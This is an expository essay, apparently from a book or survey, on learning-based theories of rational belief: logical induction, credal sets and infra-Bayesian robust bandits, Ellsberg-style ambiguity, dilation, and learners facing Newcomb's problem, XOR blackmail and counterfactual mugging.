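On any given day, a logical inductor's beliefs need not be a probability function. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a ticket that pays a dollar if "1 + 1 = 2" is true costs 90 cents, and a ticket that pays a dollar if "1 + 1 ≠ 2" is true costs 5 cents. Anyone can buy both for 95 cents and collect a dollar. The algorithm lists prices for only finitely many sentences, and any sentence not yet on the list has a price of zero by default. So a sentence and its negation can both have a price of zero until one of them is listed.

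The forecaster could still write down the list each evening, given enough computing power, but no program can compute the coherent probability function that the prices approach. When the sentences describe the digits of an unknown sequence, this function dominates Solomonoff's predictor M. Because it is also coherent, no program can approximate it from below, and the daily prices both rise and fall as they approach it.

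### Dutch book argument or learning guarantee

Garrabrant and colleagues describe their criterion as a weakening of the ban on Dutch books. De Finetti's bookie needs only one set of bets that is sure to win, however he finds it, whereas a trader has to find its bets efficiently and be able to win without limit. A forecaster can therefore accept Dutch books and still meet the criterion, as long as no efficient trader can make unlimited profit from them.

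This means that nobody can fail the logical induction criterion in any finite number of days, whereas the forecaster with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain failed de Finetti's test on her first morning. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if you change its prices on finitely many days, so it could price every sentence at zero on day 23. The criterion therefore doesn't constrain what anyone should believe about a particular digit today, or require credences held at the same time to be consistent with one another.

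I think logical induction belongs in the learning tradition, even though its test comes from Dutch book arguments. The traders resemble the advisers in a regret bound, and the factors of 2^(k+b) act as a prior over them. But a trader doesn't need to predict whether a sentence is true. If the sentence and its double negation have different prices, the trader can buy the cheaper ticket and sell the other. Ramsey and de Finetti took coherence as a requirement on belief, whereas here a reasoner learns it under pressure from such traders.

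The algorithm's learning guarantee is slow. The argument for the algorithm implies that trader k with budget b can gain at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For the twentieth trader on the list, with a budget of $1, that is about $6.3 million, and any trader with an interesting strategy is likely to be much further down. No program can calculate in general how long a theorem's price will take to get close to $1, because such a program could also determine which sentences have proofs, which is impossible.

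A logical inductor must also use more computing power than the traders it competes with. If its prices took only polynomial time to calculate, a trader could work out today's price for the sentence that is true exactly if that price is below 50 cents. The trader could then determine whether the sentence was true before placing its order, and make at least 50 cents each time. This is Putnam's diagonal argument again, with efficient programs in place of computable ones. Limiting the traders more strictly, for example to n² steps, allows a faster inductor that detects fewer patterns.

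Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is impractical because it uses resources inefficiently and has no way to select which questions are worth working on. They hope it will be a useful ideal from which people can derive workable methods, as Solomonoff's predictor has been.

### Limiting which gambles an agent must accept

Another approach is to limit what the agent has to recognize instead of what the bookie can find. Benavoli, Facchini and colleagues (2017), in *Sum-Of-Squares for bounded rationality*, start from a theory developed by Peter Williams and Walley, in which an agent's beliefs are the set of gambles she would accept. The theory requires her to accept every gamble that can't lose. With a coin, she only has to check two outcomes. But suppose the outcome is a pair of real numbers, x and y, and the gamble pays

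4x⁴ + 4x³y − 3x²y² + 5y⁴

The polynomial 4x⁴ + 4x³y − 3x²y² + 5y⁴ is never negative, because it equals (2x² − 2y² + xy)² + (y² + 2xy)², but few people would notice. Deciding whether a polynomial can be negative is NP-hard in general, so no known method does this efficiently for every polynomial. Checking whether a polynomial is a sum of squares is much easier. Benavoli and colleagues therefore require the agent to accept only gambles that she can efficiently recognize as safe, such as sums of squares.

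The polynomial x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1 is a standard example of one that is never negative but isn't a sum of squares. Under the relaxed rule, the agent may turn it down. In the original theory, her set of acceptable gambles corresponds to a credal set, and every acceptable gamble has an expected value of at least zero under each distribution in that set. This correspondence depends on her accepting every safe gamble. If her set leaves out the polynomial, a separating hyperplane gives a way of valuing gambles that is at least zero for everything she accepts but negative for the polynomial. No probability distribution can give a negative expected value to a payoff that is never negative, so some of the valuations that represent her beliefs don't come from any probability distribution.

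Unlike logical induction, this is still a theory of consistency. The agent can satisfy or violate its rules at the very start, and satisfying them doesn't guarantee that she will learn anything. She may miss some sure profits, but she never has to solve an intractable problem to count as rational.

### Estimates without credences

Oesterheld and colleagues describe an agent that makes a series of decisions without assigning credences to sentences. Each time, it chooses an option, estimates that option's reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then receives the actual reward. The agent is like the forecaster who knew only what she had earned by buying, selling and staying at home.

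The agent compares itself with a list of hypotheses, which are efficient programs that recommend an option and promise a reward in each round. It is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by choosing what it recommends. The agent can go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

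Suppose that in each round the agent must choose between receiving the value of a remote binary digit of π and receiving a sure payment x, which varies between rounds. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly x. The promise is always met, so the agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely often, and from some point on the agent's estimate is at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the digits are unpredictable, they pay 0.5 on average, which is more than promised, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least 0.49 too. The same holds for any promise below one half. The agent's estimates therefore rise at least to the larger of x and one half, and since it can't overestimate, it must earn that much on average. It can do so only by taking the digit when x is below one half and the sure payment when x is above it,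 in nearly every round. The agent thus bets as if it had a credence of 0.5 in each digit, although its beliefs include no such credence.

The criterion also handles a decision that a logically omniscient agent can't. One option pays 0.5. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew which option it would take would prefer the other one, because the second option is worth 1 if it takes the first and 0 if it takes the second. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the 0.5, because a hypothesis that recommends this option and predicts a reward of 0.5 is always right, whereas the second option pays nothing whenever the agent chooses it.

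If some option always guarantees a certain reward, such as keeping one's money by refusing every bet, the agent learns to earn at least that much on average. Oesterheld and colleagues conclude from this that it avoids Dutch books in the limit. This is weaker than logical induction's guarantee, because the agent's total losses to a bookie could still grow without bound if the losses became rare enough. The criterion also concerns only the reward for the present decision, not its effect on later ones.

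In return, the agent has to do much less than set a price for every sentence, and Oesterheld and colleagues show that agents with limited computing power can meet their criterion. Their theory concerns only what an agent learns over a long series of decisions. They don't claim to know at what odds someone should bet today on Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, because they think no theory could settle that kind of question in practice.

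## Sets of distributions for a world outside the hypothesis class

In each round of a betting game, a predictor prepares two yes-or-no questions, A and B, and asks a bettor one of them. The answer to each is as likely to be yes as no, independently of the other. The bettor can say yes, say no or decline to bet. He wins 1.1 if he is right and loses 1 if he is wrong. The predictor knows both answers and how the bettor would reply to each question.

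Suppose the bettor's beliefs take the form of a single probability distribution, in which the predictor's choice of question has nothing to do with the answers. He then expects to gain 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 from each bet, so he always bets. But whenever he would get at least one question wrong, the predictor asks him that one. He wins only if he would have got both right, which has a chance of 1/4, so his real expectation per round is

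0.25 × 1.1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475

A second bettor has a credal set, the kind of belief that one-sided betting prices also lead to. His set contains every distribution in which the two answers are independent and each is equally likely to be yes or no, however the predictor's choice of question depends on them. He values each plan at its lowest expected payoff across the set. If he plans to say yes to both questions, the lowest expected payoff comes from the distribution in which the predictor asks A whenever the answer to A is no, and B when only the answer to B is no. That plan is worth −0.475, as is any other plan for answering both questions. A plan to bet on only one question is worth −0.5 and declining is worth 0, so he declines.

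Some advocates of credal sets call this a Dutch book against the first bettor, but it doesn't meet de Finetti's definition. The first bettor loses only in expectation and can win any given round. The predictor also knows more than he does, like the bookie who has seen tomorrow's weather. Avoiding the loss doesn't require a credal set, because a bettor with a single distribution would also decline if he thought the predictor tended to pick questions that he gets wrong. He only has to believe that his reply affects which question he gets, not that it changes the right answer.

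Both bettors could do better than declining if they can toss a coin in secret. A bettor who hears the question and then lets a fair coin choose his reply is right half the time whatever the predictor does, so he earns 0.05 a round. The worst-case rule recommends this as long as the set rules out a predictor who can foresee the coin. Kosoy (2024) notes in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* that for an agent with a credal set, randomizing can be strictly better than every fixed choice, which never happens with a single distribution.

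### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

The better argument for credal sets is about learning. An exact description of the physical world would be far too complex for any agent in it to use, as Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. Other learners make the problem worse. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. But a strategy that learns to do well against everything in the class may not belong to it, and if Bob uses such a strategy, Alice's assumption about him is false.

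A credal set allows a hypothesis to describe only part of the world, and such a hypothesis can be true even when every complete description in the class is false. Suppose it rains every Sunday, while the weather on other days follows no rule that the forecaster could write down. The hypothesis "Sundays are wet" is still true, and its credal set contains every distribution that assigns probability 1 to rain on Sundays, whatever probabilities that distribution assigns to the weather on other days.

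An ordinary hypothesis also has to assign probabilities to the other six days, and these can keep the forecaster from learning about Sundays. Say one hypothesis gives rain a chance of 0.99 on Sundays and 0.5 on other days, while a second gives it 0.5 on Sundays and 0.8 on other days. If every Sunday is wet for twenty weeks, along with four in five of the other days, conditionalization favours the second hypothesis by about 13,000 to one. If she began with equal credence in the two, her forecast of rain for the next Sunday is still about 0.5. She could add a third hypothesis that combines the first's forecast for Sundays with the second's for other days. But with two options for each of ten parts of the world, she would need 1,024 hypotheses to cover every combination.

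Kosoy's main example is a city that has to set its traffic lights. One road leads from a residential district to the beach, another leads from the district to the cinema, and a third crosses both. Residents make a stable number of leisure trips on average, but the split between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights themselves. A hypothesis specifies the average number of leisure trips and the average traffic on the third road, but not the split. In another example, a doctor adjusts a patient's medicines each month. Studies show how the doses affect two of the three symptoms, apart from a few unknown parameters for each patient, and nobody can predict the third symptom.

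### The robust bandit game

These examples are robust bandits, which Kosoy first called imprecise bandits. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and sees only the result of the arm she chose. In the robust version, a hypothesis h assigns each arm x a credal set h(x) of distributions over outcomes. One hypothesis in the class is true, and the learner doesn't know which. In each of T rounds:

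1. The learner chooses an arm x.
2. Nature chooses any distribution in the true hypothesis's credal set for x.
3. Chance draws an outcome y from that distribution, and the learner sees it.
4. The learner receives a reward r(x, y), where r is a function she knows.

Nature can choose a different distribution every time, and can take the learner's past choices into account. The value of an arm is the lowest expected reward that its credal set allows, and the value V of the game is the value of the best arm. The learner's regret is

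R = T·V − her expected total reward

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) includes an example with two arms that each pay 1 or nothing. The first pays with probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Their values are 0.3 and 0.4, so V is 0.4 and the standard for 1,000 rounds is 400.

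This standard is less demanding than comparison with the best adviser. If the first arm's chance stays at 0.7 and the second's at 0.4, a learner who always plays the second arm has no regret, even though the first would have earned her 300 more. Appel and Kosoy accept the weaker standard because the stronger one cannot always be met. They cite a family of problems in which each round has several steps and regret against the best policy in hindsight must grow exponentially with the number of steps.

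Now suppose she doesn't know which interval belongs to which arm. She tries the first arm. If it pays at least 0.4 on average, she has no regret, and it doesn't matter that she can't tell which hypothesis is true. If it pays less, the first arm can't be the one with the interval from 0.4 to 0.8, so she switches to the second. Nature can hide the truth from her only by paying her well. (She also has to allow for bad luck, so she can't avoid regret altogether.)

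Several hypotheses can be true at once, such as "the second arm yields at least 0.4" and "the second arm yields at least 0.6". If both are true, a learner with low regret against every hypothesis will average about 0.6 or better. But if the only true hypothesis in her class is that anything can happen, the guarantee is worthless, because V is then the worst possible reward, and every learner gets at least that much.

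### What learners can guarantee

Kosoy proved that a learner can keep its regret over T rounds from growing faster than about √T when each hypothesis fixes certain averages by linear equations, as in the traffic example. The average regret per round then shrinks roughly like 1/√T, even with infinitely many arms. The bound is weaker when the hypotheses have more unknown numbers or when the equations allow only outcomes near the edge of what is possible.

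Inequalities are much harder than equations. In one family of problems with D dimensions, as the equations approach inequalities, any learner's regret over T rounds must grow about as fast as T^((D−3)/(D−1)). With 21 dimensions that is T^0.9, which is about 250,000 over a million rounds, ignoring constant factors, compared with 1,000 for √T. This limitation matters because people naturally express partial knowledge in inequalities, such as "at least 40% of days are wet".

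Appel and Kosoy improved the bound for linear equations so that it grows in proportion to the number of dimensions rather than to its square. They also proved a √T bound for tasks in which the learner moves between a finite number of states, where the best earlier bound grew like T^(2/3). Their method makes forecasts with a betting market, an idea partly from logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor, whose strategy makes money if the hypothesis is true and the forecasts lie outside its credal set. The market chooses forecasts that keep the bettors' total wealth constant. No bettor can keep winning forever, so the forecasts must come close to the credal set of any true hypothesis. One more bettor wagers that rewards will be lower than forecast, which prevents the forecasts from being too optimistic.

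None of these methods was guaranteed to run in a reasonable time. Kosoy and Pathak found one that runs in polynomial time for linear equations when the possible arms and the possible outcomes each form a ball. Their learner starts with a narrow, optimistic guess about which average outcomes each arm allows, and plays the arm with the best worst case according to that guess. While the average outcome fits the guess, the rewards are about as good as expected. When it doesn't, the learner widens the guess, which happens only about log T times. The learner may never discover some of the outcomes that nature could have produced, but those do no harm if nature never produces them. Its regret grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors.

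Small changes make the problem NP-hard, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (a triangle or its counterpart in more dimensions) or letting the arms form a polytope (a shape with flat faces). If the arms form a simplex, however, the problem stays easy, because the learner only has to consider the corners and can use a version of exponential weights. In the hard cases, finding the best arm is intractable even for someone who knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which that step is easy but learning is still hard.

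The simplex of outcomes matters most here. It is the natural shape when the list of possible results is finite, as it is for the patient with three symptoms. Credal sets therefore solve part of the problem that motivated them. They let an agent learn something true about a world too complex to describe, but so far the agent can learn efficiently only with hypotheses of a rather special form.

### Experiments with worst-case agents

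Kosoy and Appel call their wider theory of learning with such sets infra-Bayesianism. Aryal and colleagues built a small agent based on this theory and compared it with Bayesian agents.

In the example with two intervals, the infra-Bayesian agent always plays the second arm because its worst case is better. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain of one pair of chances, and some of those pairs favour the first arm. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed chances would also choose the second arm. They also say neither agent learns here. The infra-Bayesian agent would keep playing the second arm however often the first paid more.

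A second experiment did involve learning. One arm paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent didn't know which was which. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also had a small chance of losing 1,000. The Bayesian agents assigned a prior probability to the world being risky, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent didn't assign one and prepared for the worse case. The table shows median regret for agents that choose the arm with the highest estimated value.

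| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Rate of disasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 0.99 for risky | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 0.01 for risky | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 0.01 for risky | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent beat only a Bayesian whose prior was badly wrong, and it did worse in mostly safe worlds. Its regret of 39.6 there amounts to 99 plays of the worse arm, each adding 0.4. The experiment also doesn't test the main argument for credal sets, because both kinds of agent had the safe and the risky worlds among their hypotheses, so the truth was always in the class. It measures how much regret an agent takes on to protect against a bad prior.

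### Choosing the decision rule by learnability

An agent with a credal set needs a rule for choosing between acts, and the worst-case rule is one candidate. Kosoy has proposed testing these rules by learnability too. A rule gives each credal set over possible histories a score, and the agent wants the policy with the highest score. A class of hypotheses is learnable under the rule if some policy comes as close as one likes to the best possible score under every hypothesis in the class, provided the agent cares enough about the distant future.

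The worst-case rule passes for some natural classes, such as environments with finitely many states in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. Any fixed mixture of the best and worst cases does too, such as one with a weight of 0.3 on the best case and 0.7 on the worst. Rules that never score a set below one of its subsets also seem to pass, but they are of little interest because using one amounts to assuming that the environment will be favorable.

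Adding two worst cases fails in general. Suppose an agent wants apples and pears, and scores an act by its lowest expected number of apples plus its lowest expected number of pears. Each day it can take a closed box, which contains one apple or one pear, or go to a stall that gives 0.1 apples and 0.8 pears on average. Under one hypothesis, the box is equally likely to contain either fruit, so the box scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and the stall scores 0.9. Under another, the chance of an apple can be anything from 0 to 1, so the box scores 0 + 0 = 0 and the stall still scores 0.9.

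If the boxes keep producing apples and pears equally often, the agent must keep taking boxes, or it will do badly under the first hypothesis. But the second hypothesis also allows equal numbers, so under that hypothesis the agent's lowest average of pears is at most about 0.5. Its lowest average of apples is at most 0.1, since the boxes might never contain an apple. Its score is therefore at most about 0.6, whereas going to the stall every day would have scored 0.9. So no policy does well under both hypotheses.

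Kosoy left open whether any other continuous rules pass the test. If none did, learnability would provide a new argument for worst-case reasoning that doesn't depend on axioms about preferences. The argument would still be incomplete, because the mixtures of best and worst case also pass, and the test doesn't determine how much weight to give the best case. Kosoy and Pathak's 2026 paper doesn't address the question, and supports the worst-case rule by citing a representation theorem from the consistency tradition.

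### Ellsberg's urns and the Gilboa–Schmeidler axioms

That theorem grew out of a debate about preferences that Daniel Ellsberg started in 1961. In his example, one urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and a second contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball from each urn, and you can buy bets that pay $100 if the ball from a given urn is red, or if it is black. Most people would pay the same for a bet on red as for a bet on black from the same urn, but would pay less for either bet on the second urn.

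No single distribution fits these values, at least if every dollar is worth the same. Under a single distribution, the values of the two bets on each urn must add up to $100, so if red and black are equally good, every bet is worth $50. With a credal set, the chance of red from the second urn might range from 0.4 to 0.6. Under the worst-case rule, both bets on that urn are then worth $40, while bets on the first urn are still worth $50. In the example that Gilboa and colleagues used against Savage, people who prefer the known coin to the untested one show the same pattern.

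A defender of Savage can reply that Ellsberg only found a common mistake. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) responded with their own axioms. They kept the requirements that preferences be complete, transitive and continuous, and that an act at least as good in every state be at least as good overall, but they weakened the independence axiom. The usual version requires that mixing two acts with any third act, in the same proportions, never change the preference between them. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third act has the same outcome in every state. They also add uncertainty aversion: if two acts are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

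The second urn shows why someone might accept the change. Bets on red and on black are each worth $40, but if you let a fair coin decide which colour to bet on, your chance of winning is exactly 0.5 whatever the urn contains, so the mixture is worth $50. Under the usual independence axiom, a mixture of two equally good bets can't be better than either. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved from their weaker axioms that the agent ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over a closed convex set of distributions, and that her preferences determine the set uniquely.

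The dispute within the consistency tradition is therefore over which axioms a rational agent must satisfy. But the uniqueness result assumes the worst-case rule. One agent might give red a probability range of 0.3 to 0.7, and weight the best case by a quarter and the worst case by three quarters. It would make the same choices among bets on the ball's colour as an agent that uses the worst-case rule with a range of 0.4 to 0.6. Kosoy's test can't separate the two rules either, because both pass it.

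### Elga's bets and dilation

In Elga's objection to imprecise credences, the forecaster with a range of 0.5 to 0.8 misses a sure 5 cents by refusing a rain ticket for 55 cents and then a dry-day ticket for 40. She can follow the worst-case rule and still get the 5 cents if she knows that both offers are coming. Once she has the rain ticket, buying the other replaces a worst-case expected value of −5 cents with a certain gain of 5. She can therefore predict that she will buy the second ticket, which makes the first worth buying. If the second offer is a surprise, she misses the gain, but she could not have known that a sure gain was available when she refused the first ticket.

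A more troubling problem is dilation, in which new evidence makes a belief less precise whatever the evidence turns out to be. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and draws a ball from Ellsberg's second urn, where the chance of red is between 0.4 and 0.6. They tell you only whether the two "match", meaning heads with red or tails with black. Before the announcement, your credence in heads is exactly 0.5. If they match, heads is now as likely as red, and if they don't, heads is as likely as black. In either case, your credence in heads now ranges from 0.4 to 0.6.

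A bookie can profit from this. He offers you a ticket for $45 that pays $100 on heads, and you buy it because you value it at $50. After either announcement its worst-case value is $40, so you sell it back to him for $41 and have lost $4 for certain. If you foresee this, you will refuse the ticket, or pay up to $5 not to hear the announcement. An agent who conditionalizes on a single distribution never has a reason to pay to avoid free information of this kind.

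Joyce and others reply that the wider range is the right response to the evidence. Once you know the coin and the ball match, a bet on heads is a bet on a ball from an urn you know little about. This makes dilation less strange, but it doesn't prevent the loss of $4.

Infra-Bayesians prevent the loss by changing the rule for updating. As Aryal and colleagues explain, the agent doesn't simply discard the possibilities that an observation rules out. For each distribution in the set, it keeps a record of what it would have earned in them. Let p be the chance of red. The coin and ball match with a chance of 0.5 whatever p is. If you plan to keep the ticket after either announcement, its expected payoff is

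0.5 × 100p + 0.5 × 100(1 − p) = $50

for every p. If you plan to sell for $41 after a match and otherwise keep the ticket, the expected payoff is 0.5 × 41 + 0.5 × 100(1 − p), which is only $40.50 when p is 0.6. So when you hear that they match, you keep the ticket.

With a single distribution, the ruled-out possibilities add the same amount to the value of every remaining option, so they don't affect the choice and the rule reduces to conditionalization. With a credal set, the agent's choice after a match depends on what the agent would have won if there had been no match. Some philosophers will find that as odd as dilation itself, but the rule removes the sure loss, and the agent can still learn which hypothesis is true.

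### Sets that never narrow

The wider an agent's credal set, the less likely it is to exclude the truth, but a set can be too wide to learn from. Consider the priors for a coin that give heads, after h heads in N tosses, a credence of

(h + sm) / (N + s)

where m is the credence in heads at the start and s measures how strongly the prior resists new evidence. Laplace's rule is the case with m = 1/2 and s = 2. Suppose the forecaster's set includes every m between 0 and 1 and every positive s. After a thousand heads in a row, it still includes priors with m close to 0 and an s of many millions, whose credence in heads is close to 0. Her range for the next toss therefore stays at essentially 0 to 1, and no finite amount of evidence will narrow it.

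Walley's remedy was to fix s. With s = 2, her range is again 0 to 1 at first, but after N tosses it runs from h/(N + 2) to (h + 2)/(N + 2). After a thousand heads in a row, the range is 0.998 to 1. She can thus begin with no opinion about the coin and still learn as fast as someone who uses Laplace's rule. But she has to choose s, and her initial ignorance gives her no basis for choosing one value over another. Precise priors have the same problem, and they need a value for m as well.

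In robust bandits, the learner avoids the problem differently, by finding out which hypotheses to rely on without narrowing the credal set in any of them. She doesn't need to narrow her beliefs about how residents divide their trips between the beach and the cinema, as long as she learns how many trips to plan for. This works only if the class contains useful hypotheses, so a credal set can reduce the dependence on prior assumptions but can't remove it.

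### Multiple beliefs from limits on data

Nabil Al-Najjar's *Decision Makers as Statisticians* (2009) derives multiple beliefs from learning theory without assuming that agents dislike uncertainty. Its agents observe independent draws from one unknown distribution and estimate probabilities by frequencies. They want these estimates to be simultaneously reliable for all the events they consider, whatever the distribution.

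Whether this is possible depends on which events they consider. Suppose the forecaster records each day's rainfall in millimetres, and the amounts are independent draws from one distribution. For events of the form "less than x millimetres", a thousand days are enough for her to be at least 98% confident that all her frequencies are within 0.05 of the true probabilities. If she considers arbitrary sets of amounts, no number of days is enough, because the set of exactly the amounts she has recorded has a frequency of 1 but may have a true probability of 0.

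She must therefore limit the events she tries to learn about. Her data then determine the probabilities of those events but leave a range for others, so many distributions fit everything she has learned. Someone else may choose different events and reach different beliefs. Al-Najjar shows that such disagreements can persist even with unlimited shared data and when each person knows how the other reasons.

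The result for unlimited data relies on probabilities that are only finitely additive. Under countable additivity, the probabilities of "less than x millimetres" would determine those of all other events in the standard theory of rainfall amounts, so with unlimited data no disagreement would remain. With any finite amount of data, the problem remains under either kind of additivity. But even when a range of distributions fits the data, the forecaster need not adopt the whole range as her credal set. She could pick one distribution as her belief and bet on it, and Al-Najjar's argument would give her no reason to think that another was better supported.

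## Whether a kind of belief must be learnable

When Kosoy claimed, in the comments on Finnveden's post, that a world model's type signature has meaning only together with a learning algorithm, the target was the way philosophers usually study choice. Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best expected effects, so it needs a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to their effects. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that the agent would be most pleased to learn she had chosen. Jeffrey's desirability formula is a standard version of it, and it needs only a joint probability distribution over acts and outcomes. Both theories start from an agent who already has a model of the right form. Kosoy's argument against them runs roughly as follows:

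1. These theories take a model of a particular form as given and ask what to choose.
2. Realistic agents have to learn everything they know, so they have a model of that form only if some algorithm can produce it from experience.
3. What the parts of a learned model stand for depends on how the agent learned them. An arrow in a learned causal graph may not stand for physical causation.
4. The form of a model therefore has no definite meaning without a learning algorithm, and neither does the question of what someone with such a model should choose.

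If agents have to learn everything, it follows only that no agent has an unlearnable model. The conclusion about meaning depends on the point about arrows, which Kosoy supports with a well-known puzzle.

### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published the puzzle in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb. The forecaster can take only a closed box, or both that box and an open one that contains $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected her to take only that box, and nothing if it expected her to take both.

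Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because that gets her $1,000 more whatever the closed box contains. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, she can expect $990,000 that way and $11,000 if she takes both.

Now suppose she plays every day and knows only what each choice has earned her so far. Taking one box has earned about a million dollars a day and taking both has earned very little, so she takes one. Kosoy says that any reinforcement learning algorithm (one that learns from rewards) will end up doing the same. Such a learner looks like a causal decision theorist, because in its model nothing causes its actions, while its observations depend on what it has done. But the model also treats taking one box as a cause of finding the money, even though the predictor filled the box beforehand. Finnveden replied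 that learners of this kind follow evidential decision theory in most or all situations. The same behaviour can be described as following either theory, which rather supports Kosoy's point.

"Any algorithm" is too strong, however. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study a predictor that knows how likely the learner is to take one box but can't foresee what it will do on a given day. If the learner takes one box with probability q, the closed box is full with probability q. In their version, a full box is worth 10 and the open box 5, so the expected payoffs are:

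- 10q for taking one box;
- 10q + 5 for taking both;
- 5 + 5q on average, for a learner who mixes the two in these proportions.

The average is highest when q is 1, but on any day taking both boxes pays 5 more. Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner keeps trying both acts, comes to estimate their payoffs accurately and increasingly picks the better one, it can settle only on taking both boxes. It then earns 5 a day instead of 10.

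They compare this with a self-driving car. If the car drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, and other drivers can't tell which day it is, the careful days look better. Once other drivers know the car is always careful, they cut in front of it.

In such environments, a single estimate for each act has the wrong form, because an act's payoff depends on how likely the agent was to choose it. The estimates may keep changing forever. In the Death in Damascus problem, Death goes to whichever of two cities he expects you to be in, so the best policy is to choose between them by tossing a fair coin. A learner that usually picks the city with the higher estimate, and occasionally tries the other, never chooses the two with equal probability. Bell and colleagues show that its policy never settles.

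Kosoy's result therefore holds when the predictor foresees the act itself, as in most versions of the puzzle. Aryal and colleagues report that their infra-Bayesian agent also takes one box. In the exchange with Demski, Kosoy accepted that a predictor who responds to the agent's probabilities is harder to learn about.

### XOR blackmail

In Newcomb's problem, evidential decision theory earns more than causal decision theory. XOR blackmail reverses this. ("XOR" is the logician's "exclusive or".) A house has a 1% chance of termites, which would do $1 million of damage. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict what the owner will do. He sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if one of these is true:

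- there are no termites and the owner will pay;
- there are termites and the owner will not pay.

| Owner's policy | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if a letter comes | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, pays $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse if a letter comes | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing | $10,000 |

An owner who receives a letter would be glad to learn that she will pay, because that would mean the house has no termites. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends paying. Causal decision theory recommends refusing, since paying doesn't affect the termites, and refusing saves an average of $990 a round.

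When the problem repeats, a learner that averages what has followed each response to a letter will go wrong, because there were never termites after it paid and always termites after it refused. Kosoy doesn't expect ordinary reinforcement learning to guarantee much here, because the environment contains a predictor more complex than the learner. Kosoy's solution uses incomplete hypotheses, the credal sets that describe only part of the world.

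One such hypothesis fixes only the infestation rate p and the cost c, and leaves open when letters arrive. If it is true, an agent that refuses every letter can guarantee an average payoff of −pc a round, which is −$10,000 with these numbers. A learner with a guarantee for this hypothesis must earn at least that much in the long run. Always paying would average −$10,990, so the learner must eventually stop paying, except in a small fraction of rounds.

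Kosoy describes p as the chance of termites whether or not a letter has come. This must mean the overall rate, not the chance after each letter, because an agent that refuses gets letters only when there are termites. The hypothesis has to fix that rate and allow any connection between letters and termites. The agent must also compare whole plans, as the infra-Bayesian update rule requires, not just the odds after a letter arrives.

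A rival hypothesis says that if you pay, there will be no termites. It is false as a claim about physical causes, but it fits everything the agent will ever see. It still doesn't lead the agent back to paying, because it doesn't guarantee that a letter will come. Without a letter there is nothing to pay, and the worst case is termites in every round. The rival therefore guarantees only −c, or −$1 million a round, and an agent that refuses to pay does far better than that.

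Suppose we strengthen the rival by adding that letters come in 99% of rounds, as they do for someone who always pays. Its guarantee rises to −$10,990, because the agent pays $1,000 in 99% of rounds and may have termites in the other 1%. This is still worse than −$10,000, so the learner can stop paying without working out whether payment prevents termites.

### Counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks you for $100. If it lands tails, he gives you $10,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid after heads. Someone who pays when asked gains an average of $4,950 a round, and someone who refuses gains nothing. Yet once the coin has landed heads, paying costs you $100 and gains you nothing, so both causal and evidential decision theory recommend refusing.

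In 2019 Kosoy thought incomplete hypotheses failed here. When the coin lands tails, the predictor responds to what you would have done in that round if it had landed heads. No hypothesis in the class could express this dependence, and Kosoy didn't see how any agent could learn it from observation.

Kosoy's remedy was to let the agent commit before the toss. On some days it could commit to paying if asked, and on others to refusing. It would then receive the $10,000 only on days when it had committed to paying, so it could compare the two commitments just as it compares acts. Demski worried that an agent might make a foolish commitment before it knew enough, and suffer for it forever. Kosoy answered that commitments must expire after a finite time, and treated environments where a single mistake does permanent damage as a separate problem.

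Kosoy's view of the problem has since changed. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy said that infra-Bayesianism basically solves counterfactual mugging along with the other paradoxes. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* shows how, using a richer kind of hypothesis in which the prediction is part of the hidden state of the world and nature may choose any prediction. If the agent then acts contrary to the prediction, that branch of events disappears together with its probability. The remaining probabilities sum to less than one, as in Solomonoff's predictor, but here the missing probability represents a logical contradiction.

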